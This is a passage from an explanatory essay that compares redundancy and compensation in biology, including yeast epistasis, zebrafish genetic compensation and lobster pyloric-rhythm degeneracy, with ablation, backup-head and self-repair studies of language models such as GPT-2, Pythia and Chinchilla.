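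Triple mutants can also show what substitutes for a known pair of genes when both are deleted. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* describes a screen in yeast lacking both ASF1 and CAC1, two partly redundant genes whose proteins help package DNA. By deleting further genes in this strain, the researchers found that a protein called Rdh54 compensates for losing both. They only had to test triples containing this pair, rather than every triple in the genome.

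### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation applies nearly the same design to language models. Gong and colleagues start from a set S of components known to matter, such as the three name movers that copy "Mary" to the output. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed, and look for heads whose ablation has a much larger effect in the second case.

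Let z(M) be the list of logits for all tokens after the ablation of a set M, with z(∅) for the intact model. The effects of ablating a head u are

δz(u) = z(∅) − z(u) in the intact model,

δz(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u) once S is gone.

The four lists of logits correspond to the geneticists' four genotypes, with S in the role of one gene and u in the role of the other. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

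score(u) = E[δz(u | S)] − E[δz(u)].

E measures size as the variance of the changes in the logits, averaged over the prompts. The variance weights each token by the probability that the intact model assigns to it. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and E correctly counts such a change as zero. E doesn't use the right answer, so the method requires no labels.

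Gong and colleagues also show how the change in effect relates to interactions between particular heads. For two heads, they define the interaction as the joint effect minus the two single effects:

I(u, s) = δz(u, s) − δz(u) − δz(s).

Interactions of higher order are whatever remains of a joint effect once all smaller groups are accounted for. If S contains two heads, s and t, then

δz(u | S) = δz(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t).

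With three name movers there are seven interaction terms (three pairs, three triples and one group of four). Conditional co-ablation measures only their sum, which takes little compute, but terms of opposite sign may cancel. The equation is also an identity that holds for any model, so we can't use it to find what mechanism produces an interaction.

The final score can also miss a change, because it compares only the sizes of the effects. If removing S made a head lower certain logits by as much as it used to raise them, the sum of the head's interactions would be large, but its score would be zero.

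The proof that single ablations can miss a dormant backup uses a small constructed model. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it has been removed. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activity of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The model's logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)a_b] w,

where a_b is the activity of b and w is the contribution that favours the right answer. With S present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b does. Ablating b has no effect, and neither does a slight change in its activity. The same holds for n, which isn't in the equation at all. After the removal of S the bracket equals a_b, so b supplies the whole of w and ablating it destroys the answer, while ablating n still does nothing.

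One such model is enough for the proof, so the proof doesn't show whether real backups are this well hidden. It also doesn't rule out finding them from relations between components in the intact model.

### The backup name movers again

Removing the three name mover heads alone barely changes GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. When Gong and colleagues also removed the eight documented backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head individually. Geneticists would call this a strong negative interaction.

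They then tested whether their score could find the eight backups among the 141 heads other than the name movers. They measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best attribution method that used only the intact model, which estimates each head's importance from gradients, reached 0.665. Single ablation reached 0.603. Ranking the heads only by their effect after the removal of S gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the model with and without S.

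Because so few heads are backups, a ranking with a high AUC can still have many errors near the top. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, and the top twenty included six of all eight. Both results are much better than chance.

Those labels are an imperfect standard, though, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct effect on the answer after knocking out the name movers. A ranking based on nearly the same measurement scored 0.971, higher than conditional co-ablation. The test therefore partly measures agreement between two methods that use the same intervention.

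The intact model also contains usable signs of the backups, which aren't perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly their activity rose and fell together with that of the name movers, and this reached 0.93 without any ablation. The result is compatible with the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time. Whether joint removal can find the backups is a separate question from whether they were already active or took up the work after the removal.

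Other controls support the method more clearly. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage done by their removal. Using these sets as S lowered the AUC to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not just to any damage of that size. The result also didn't depend on replacing activity with zero, since the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974 when averages, resampled activity or random noise were used instead.

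Gong and colleagues next added the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They then removed the name movers and compared how much the margin fell in this circuit and in the full model. Adding the heads reduced the difference between the two falls from 0.47 to 0.24, which is better than the documented circuit's 0.30. Heads ranked only by their effect after the removal did better still, at 0.18, although they matched the documented backups less well in other ways. When the team ablated the name movers and the eight selected heads together, the margin differed by 0.99 from the margin after ablating the documented backups. They call this a close match, which seems generous for a model whose original margin is 2.57, particularly since random heads gave a difference of 1.24.

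The evidence from other circuits is positive but weaker. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, the score agreed in direction with an independent measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight models other than GPT-2, the selected heads completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads, but in three of those models they did no better than the next-best heads of the relevant kind.

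### Joint ablations in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells, with genes as its tokens. Kendiukhov (2026) ablated Geneformer's features one, two and three at a time in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. A feature here is a pattern of activity found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set.

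Kendiukhov tested eight triplets of features, seven of which each came from a single biological pathway. For every triplet, he ablated all seven combinations of its features in 200 cells and measured the effect on features in a later layer. He divided each joint effect by the sum of the single effects. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same pathway. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1 per cent of 5,000 cases and larger in seven.

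He describes this as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. "Redundancy" is misleading here, because the backup name movers showed the opposite pattern, a joint effect almost twice the sum of the separate effects. Three arrangements of two parts, A and B, show why it matters whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum. In each, the output is 1 when both parts are present and 0 when neither is.

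| Arrangement | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Joint effect compared with sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | larger |
| Each part supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | equal |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | smaller |

Kendiukhov concludes that each feature independently carries enough information about its pathway, and that Geneformer doesn't combine such features through logic that needs several at once. But if each feature were enough by itself, removing one should do little and removing all of them should do a great deal. We expect a joint effect smaller than the sum when parts depend on one another, as in yeast's nonessential complexes. It could also arise if the later features respond less and less to further disturbance. Overlapping information is a third possibility, and these ratios don't show which explanation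 is correct. The one triplet that combined two pathways had an even lower ratio, 0.56, so the effect may have little to do with features belonging to the same pathway.

The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 isn't clear evidence of a three-way interaction either. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1. A ratio of 0.74 means each pair has an effect of 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum. With only these pairwise interactions, the triplet's effect would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48, which is lower than the observed 0.59. Kuzmin and colleagues subtract the pairwise effects before calling an interaction three-way, and the same correction would be easy here because Kendiukhov ablated every pair.

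### Cost, and what counts as no interaction

Joint removal is much easier in a language model than in yeast, because researchers don't have to breed a double mutant and ablating the same heads on the same prompts gives the same result every time. But the number of combinations still grows quickly.

| | Parts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes | about 6,000 | 18 million | 36 billion |
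| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Heads in Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 178 million |

Gong and colleagues took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to ablate each head of GPT-2 small separately in both states, using 48 prompts. At that speed, all pairs would take between three and four minutes and all triples under three hours. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by present standards, took 360 seconds, so all its pairs would take about a day, all its triples about a year, and all its groups of four about 250 years. Redundant groups can be larger than four, since the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small total eleven heads.

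Conditional co-ablation requires testing fewer combinations because it tests each candidate against only one set. For the name movers it needed 283 ablation runs, while measuring all the pairwise interactions between candidates and name movers took 567 and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927. But researchers must already know a set to remove. They may not have one if every part of a mechanism has a substitute, because then no single ablation does visible damage. The yeast maps don't have this limitation, since they test pairs regardless of what the genes are thought to do.

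Another difficulty is that an interaction is a departure from the expected combined effect, and researchers must choose how to calculate that expectation. Yeast geneticists multiply fitnesses, while Gong and colleagues and Kendiukhov add effects. Suppose two single mutants each grow at half the normal rate and the double mutant grows at a tenth of the normal rate. Multiplying the fitnesses predicts growth at a quarter of the normal rate, which makes the interaction negative, whereas adding the losses predicts no growth, which makes it positive. The two predictions always differ by the product of the two losses, (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B), where f_A and f_B are the single mutants' fitnesses.

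The choice of scale raises the same problem for language models. Suppose a model has a logit margin of 3 between the right name and a wrong one, and two heads each contribute exactly 1 to it without influencing each other. Removing one head leaves a margin of 2, and removing both leaves 1, so there is no interaction on the logit scale. If the two names are the only possible answers, the probability of the right name falls from 0.953 to 0.881 after one removal and to 0.731 after both. Each single removal lowers the probability by 0.072, but the joint removal lowers it by 0.222, about one and a half times the sum of the two single drops. Measuring probabilities would therefore make the heads appear to back each other up when they don't. Logits are the better default for heads that write directly to the output, because contributions to the residual stream add up, but even there the later layers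 process the sum nonlinearly.

Measuring a single number per experiment can also hide differences between outputs. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes work on yeast signalling genes in which researchers measured the activity of many genes instead of growth. The most common kind of interaction was mixed, meaning that different groups of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. Two heads might likewise substitute for each other on the choice between "Mary" and "John" while their effects on other tokens add up.

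Whether geneticists add or multiply the effects of single knockouts matters least for the silent knockouts that led them to remove genes in pairs. If neither single mutant loses any fitness, both rules predict a healthy double mutant, so a sick one shows an interaction under either rule. The rules diverge most when removing each part alone does a lot of damage. In those cases, a claimed interaction means little unless the experimenter states which rule and scale were used to predict the joint effect.

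## What changes after a part is removed: compensation, backup and released opposition

Removing two parts together can show that one compensates for the loss of the other, but not whether it was already performing the same function or started only after the loss. Biologists therefore check whether removing a part changed the rest of the system. In several well-studied cases it did, and the result depended on how they removed the part and how soon afterwards they measured.

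### Zebrafish mutants and silenced brain areas

Geneticists can disable a gene itself, which is called a knockout, or interfere with the RNA copied from it so that the cell makes less of the protein, which is called a knockdown. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) found that a knockdown did more harm than a knockout, even though a knockout removes more of the protein. Knocking down *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels, caused severe vessel defects in zebrafish embryos, while most embryos with the gene knocked out looked normal.

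To test whether the knockdown reagent was toxic, Rossi and colleagues also injected it into the mutants. The mutants were much less sensitive to it than normal embryos, which toxicity wouldn't explain. They also made more of certain Emilin proteins, which share a structural domain with the missing protein, while the knockdown embryos did not. Giving Emilin RNA to the knockdown embryos reduced their defects. So the knockout looked harmless partly because it had changed the activity of other genes.

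*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that cells can compensate for a mutated gene in response to the breakdown of its RNA, rather than the loss of its protein. Many harmful mutations leave a gene that still produces RNA, but the RNA is faulty and the cell breaks it down. In several zebrafish and mouse mutants, this breakdown increased the activity of genes whose sequence resembled that of the faulty RNA. Mutants that produced no RNA from the gene showed no such response and had more severe defects. Two knockouts of the same gene can therefore suggest different things about its importance, because the response depends on the RNA breakdown and not on the lost function.

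The measured effect of removing a part also depends on when it is measured. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) briefly silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a precise movement, and an area called Nif in songbirds. Both the movement and the song deteriorated badly. But both skills recover spontaneously after permanent lesions of the same areas, so neither area is indispensable. In the birds, silencing Nif disturbed HVC, a downstream area that controls song. After a permanent lesion, this disturbance disappeared within days, and the song recovered in parallel.

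Removing a part suddenly can make it look too important, because the removal also upsets other parts that could do the job without it. If the loss lasts, those other parts have time to adjust, and the removed part can look less important than it was. Researchers can guard against both errors by comparing methods of removal and measuring at several times. They can also reduce the part's activity in steps, to see whether the rest of the system responds in proportion to the loss or only once the loss passes a threshold.

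A cell that loses a gene can change the expression of others over hours or days, but a language model's weights stay fixed during a forward pass, the single run from input text to logits. The components after the ablated one change their activity only because they receive different input, so every ablation is in effect a sudden lesion. Researchers could train the damaged model further and watch it recover, but training would change its weights, so the recovery would show what the model can relearn rather than how it worked before the ablation. Comparing methods of removal and grading the dose apply to language models much more directly.

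### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers are recomputed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of input.

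In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and those of layer 20 increased their own contribution to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, the responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits.

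A toy model shows why the two responses are easy to confuse. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u, and f is the response of a later component. There are two ways to make y insensitive to the removal of x:

- Erasure: f = −x, so the later component always cancels x and the output stays at 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the output stays at u.

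Setting x to zero changes nothing in either case, but an intermediate value would distinguish them. With x = u/2, erasure still gives 0, but the switch gives u/2 + u = 1.5u.

These results also weakened an early explanation of backup heads. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and Wang and colleagues had suggested that this caused GPT-2 small to develop backup heads. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without any form of dropout, and it still showed self-repair. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

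### Normalisation and erasure

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work studied whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

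Some of this repair appeared even for heads with no attention or MLP block after them. It came from normalisation, a step that the simplified description of a transformer usually leaves out. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

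Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has come back, although no other component has done anything differently.

Repair through the normalisation factor, like the zebrafish response to decaying RNA, depends on how the experimenter removes the part. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The factor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Replacing the output of another head in the same layer with zeros sometimes raised the logit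 of the right token, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

Normalisation restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is a rough indication, because the amount varied greatly between tokens and extreme values had to be capped. It also applies to the logit of a single token, and the formula gives a much smaller effect for the margin between two tokens. With a margin of 3, the same 2 per cent adds only 0.06. Normalisation should therefore matter less in experiments on "Mary" and "John", which measure a margin.

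Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In over 40 per cent of the cases tested for one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the most helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

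After a head was removed, later components sometimes restored more than it had contributed and sometimes did worse. Rushing and Nanda call the second outcome downstream breakage, which resembles the disturbance of HVC in the songbirds. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already opposing it, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. They support the claim by testing graded doses of ablation, a control that most earlier work lacked.

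They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that together carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved the core's activity in steps from its value on one statement towards its value on the partner statement. If m is the midpoint between the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the original, setting the core to a value v gives a dose of

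λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The intact model corresponds to λ = 1 and the partner's value to λ = −1. At λ = 0, the core carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing.

Standard ablations also have a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose the core's activity is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 2.5 and Δ = −3. Setting the core to zero gives λ = −1.67, which removes the evidence that the statement is true and gives the later layers stronger evidence of falsehood than the false statement would. If the two values were 4 and 3.5, zero would give λ = −15. Replacing the activity with its average works better, but not on every prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the average gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8 per cent of prompt pairs with one head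 and 40 per cent with the other.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported the verdict. They replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by a matching amount, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how strongly the component depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay, because its support falls with the core's signal, and one with a negative slope a counterweight. A neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a slope of −0.73 and an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements. On the line, its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when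 the core's signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore cancels about two-thirds of the neuron's opposition, but the neuron supports the right verdict only once the signal is almost halfway from neutral to fully reversed.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. To count as following the law, a component needed a slope reliably different from zero, which is a weaker requirement than a linear response. The proportion of counterweights also can't be generalised, because the team selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

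The lines predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, accounting for 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. But a simple curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The response is therefore smooth and approximately straight. Beyond λ = −1 it levelled off and the law no longer held.

A smooth average doesn't rule out abrupt switching either, because each point averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a component switched on abruptly for every pair, but at doses spread evenly across the range, the average would still be a straight line. Excluding this would require plotting the response separately for each pair.

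Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small. They used two of the three name movers as the core. Ten other heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes, and two barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled a head between that head and the core.

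The head with the steepest slope was a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to give. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next, and the backup name movers had slopes between −0.004 and −0.13. The classification was somewhat sensitive to the method. All ten heads passed when the reference values were chosen differently. When the team left out the measurements at λ = 1, two of the heads no longer passed, and a head that the core can't influence passed.

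### What a negative slope leaves open

Because the weights are fixed, they already determine how every component will respond when another is removed. In this sense all self-repair is present before the ablation, including repair by a backup that does nothing until then. To add anything to this, the claim about released opposition has to mean that the responding components were working against the answer in the intact model. A negative slope doesn't establish that, as three invented components with the same slope of −0.5 show.

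| | Contribution in the intact model (λ = 1) | Contribution with the core neutral (λ = 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released opponent | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Active backup | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

All three are counterweights by Ahmad and colleagues' definition and restore the same amount, but only the first opposed the answer before the removal. On the true-or-false task, many components were like the first. All the responding components that Ahmad and colleagues list for Gemma and Qwen opposed the verdict in the intact model. Of the 14 they list for Llama, however, eight had no clear effect in the intact model, so they look more like dormant backups.

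The documented backup name movers resemble the third row. Gong and colleagues found that these eight heads together already added 0.57 to the margin between the names in the intact model, and added 1.68 after the three name movers were removed. Their contribution also grew step by step as the experimenters removed more name movers, so a graded response does not prove that opposition was released.

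Gong and colleagues then checked whether this increase matters for the answer. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the output they had produced in the intact model. Without the backups' response, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest co-ablation scores lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random sets varied widely. Because the score measures growth in influence, a head that merely stops opposing the answer would score below zero. The repair by the high-scoring heads is therefore hard to explain as released opposition.

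Normalisation doesn't explain it either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and stood out more clearly from other heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the change in three of their counterweights to normalisation. This is compatible with the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda reported, because their figure describes how much of a logit comes back after a removal. The 4.5 per cent is a share of the change in one neuron's contribution to a margin when the core's signal is fully reversed or pushed further.

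### Released suppression and backup in the same model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response together. They wanted to know why compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely or deleting parts of it, sometimes does little visible damage. They used the task with "Mary" and "John" and ablated retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its logit. The fall in the margin, H, is then

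H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes. R is the suppression that copy-suppression heads stop applying, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so even if they had stopped suppressing completely, this would have accounted for less than half of the repair.

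This is good evidence that copy suppression isn't the whole explanation, but B is too broad to measure backup heads alone. It includes the retrieval heads that weren't ablated. It also includes any neuron or head that opposed the answer without qualifying as a copy-suppression head, so some of the 0.51 may be released opposition.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation to remove about the same contribution from each. The balance of the responses varied greatly between models, as the results for three of them show (in logits).

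| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Released suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Response of other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Response of MLP blocks | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in the margin | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means the margin ended up higher than before the damage. Released suppression accounted for most of the repair in the smallest model, and other heads accounted for all of it in the 1B model. The 12B model restored only about a third of the loss, partly because it had less suppression to release, about 5 per cent of its margin compared with 25 per cent in the smallest model. There is only one trained model of each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

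In the 1B model, nearly all of the positive response came from one backup head. When Gupta and colleagues held that head at its normal output, the margin still ended up 0.13 above its original value. When they held the copy-suppression heads as well, it fell by 0.82, about as much as the ablation had removed. So when the backup head couldn't respond, the suppression heads must have made up for nearly all of the loss. Normally they released none of their opposition, presumably because the backup head had restored the signal they react to. Each response can therefore substitute for the other, and an experimenter who blocked only the backup head would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

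The two responses also seem to have different triggers. Gupta and colleagues cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, while all other components still received the retrieval heads' output. The copy-suppression heads reduced their suppression, much as they did after a full ablation. The backup heads contributed about the same amount as before, or slightly less. The backup heads apparently respond to some wider change in the computation, not to the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads.

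Rushing and Nanda suggested that an earlier component may write a signal that a name still has to be copied, and that the first head to copy one also cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head acts on it. In support, they showed that the backup heads in GPT-2 small began to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Other kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have similar backups.

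Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not switched off completely. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working but contributed 1.70 logits less, and the margin fell by only 0.54. As with ablation, larger models generally repaired less of the damage. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 per cent at 410M to 91 per cent at 12B.

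### How to tell the accounts apart

The evidence favours at least two kinds of repair, the release of existing opposition and an increase in existing or dormant support. Ahmad and colleagues have shown that release is common on their task, and that earlier studies often intervened without measuring the dose. They haven't shown that release explains the backup heads, because their law fits both kinds of repair.

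Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different models, tasks and measures. GPT-2 small is the obvious model to settle it with, because researchers have already identified both its backup heads and its copy-suppression heads. They could first record whether each later head helps or opposes the answer, then lower the signal from the same three name movers in steps. Response curves for individual prompts would show whether a head changes in proportion to the reduction or switches on abruptly.

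Cutting direct connections would also be informative. Ahmad and colleagues found that the heads with the steepest slopes tend to be those whose weights are best suited to reading the core's output when computing where to attend (rank correlation 0.82 across ten heads). This suggests that the core influences these heads directly. In the Pythia models, by contrast, the backup heads hardly responded when the direct connection was cut. If GPT-2 small's backup heads do respond to such a cut, they are more like the suppression heads than Gupta and colleagues' results imply.

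The most direct test of the accounts would be to freeze heads, which means holding their outputs at their normal values. If released opposition explains the repair, freezing every component that opposes the answer in the intact model should remove nearly all of the repair, and the backups shouldn't be able to make up the loss. If the backups are a separate mechanism, much of the repair should remain until the experimenters freeze them too. They would need to freeze each group alone and then both together, with normalisation fixed throughout, because in the 1B model either response could hide the loss of the other.

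## Explaining a function that has many solutions

A function can have several solutions even in an intact system. Two healthy animals may produce the same rhythm with neurons and connections of very different strengths, so an accurate explanation of how one animal produces it can be wrong for the other. Much of the work on this problem concerns the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach movements of crabs and lobsters.

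### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

The ganglion has few neurons, researchers know how they connect, and its output is regular. In the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order: PD, LP, then PY. The PD neurons burst together with a pacemaker neuron, and this burst inhibits LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, both rebound and fire bursts, LP before PY.

To find out how precisely an animal has to tune this circuit, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses. One neuron represented the pacemaker and PD together, one LP, and one PY. Four of the synapses could each have one of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. The three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. The team also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY,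 all of which behaved like real isolated neurons. This gives

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

circuits, and they simulated every one.

About 4 million of these, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, and required a circuit to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all of them. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 per cent of the full set.

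The circuits that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero, so none of the six is necessary for the rhythm in general, although a particular circuit may need it. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in the real ganglion.

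Prinz and colleagues then looked for circuits with almost identical rhythms. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and grouped each with all the others that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every feature. This gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Within each group, most synapses still varied over the whole range, but the three groups used different versions of the pacemaker, which suggests that the pacemaker largely sets the period.

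The figure of 2.2 per cent depends on which strengths and neurons the researchers chose to combine, so it isn't the chance that a randomly built animal would have a working rhythm. Real circuits must also keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators change the properties of their neurons, and Prinz and colleagues note that this could rule out some of the solutions. More fundamentally, a database shows which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether this approach is adequate for determining how real circuits are built.

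Measurements in animals also vary considerably. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron across 22 preparations from crabs. Each conductance describes how easily potassium ions cross the cell membrane through a particular kind of channel. The highest value was between 2.9 and 4.0 times the lowest, depending on the conductance. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, count such differences between animals among the main experimental evidence for degeneracy in nervous systems, and cite further work by Schulz, Goaillard and Marder. A fourfold range is much narrower than the range of synaptic strengths in the simulations, so these measurements support the general idea without confirming its full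 extent.

### When the average neuron doesn't work

Researchers often build a model neuron by measuring each conductance in several animals and using the averages. Golowasch and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated neurons, for which they knew every conductance. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

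Two of the conductances explain the result. The table gives them in millisiemens per square centimetre.

| | Sodium | Potassium (delayed rectifier) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-spike neuron 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| One-spike neuron 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| One-spike neuron 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset after the first and enough sodium current to produce another. Nearly all the one-spike neurons have too little of one or both, so on a graph of sodium against potassium they form an L along the two axes. Their average combines the high sodium of some neurons with the high potassium of others, so it falls in the space inside the L, where neurons have enough of both.

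Reporting the spread as well as the average doesn't solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, taking correlations into account, and only 28 per cent of them fired a single spike. Separate graphs of each conductance wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because each had a single peak and showed only a tendency towards low values. The L appears when researchers plot the two conductances against each other, which requires measuring both in the same cell.

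Averaging sometimes works. Averaging the neurons that fired two spikes per burst produced a neuron that also fired two, and the same held for higher spike counts. Averaging fails when the average lies outside the region of working values, and means and variances alone aren't enough to tell whether it does.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong for the same reason. Bernard imagines that three variables describe each brain and all combinations compatible with normal vision lie on the surface of a sphere. Healthy people cluster near the north pole and people with epilepsy near the south pole. The averages of the two groups differ greatly, and a researcher might take this as evidence of impaired vision, but everyone in both groups sees normally.

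### Describing the set of solutions

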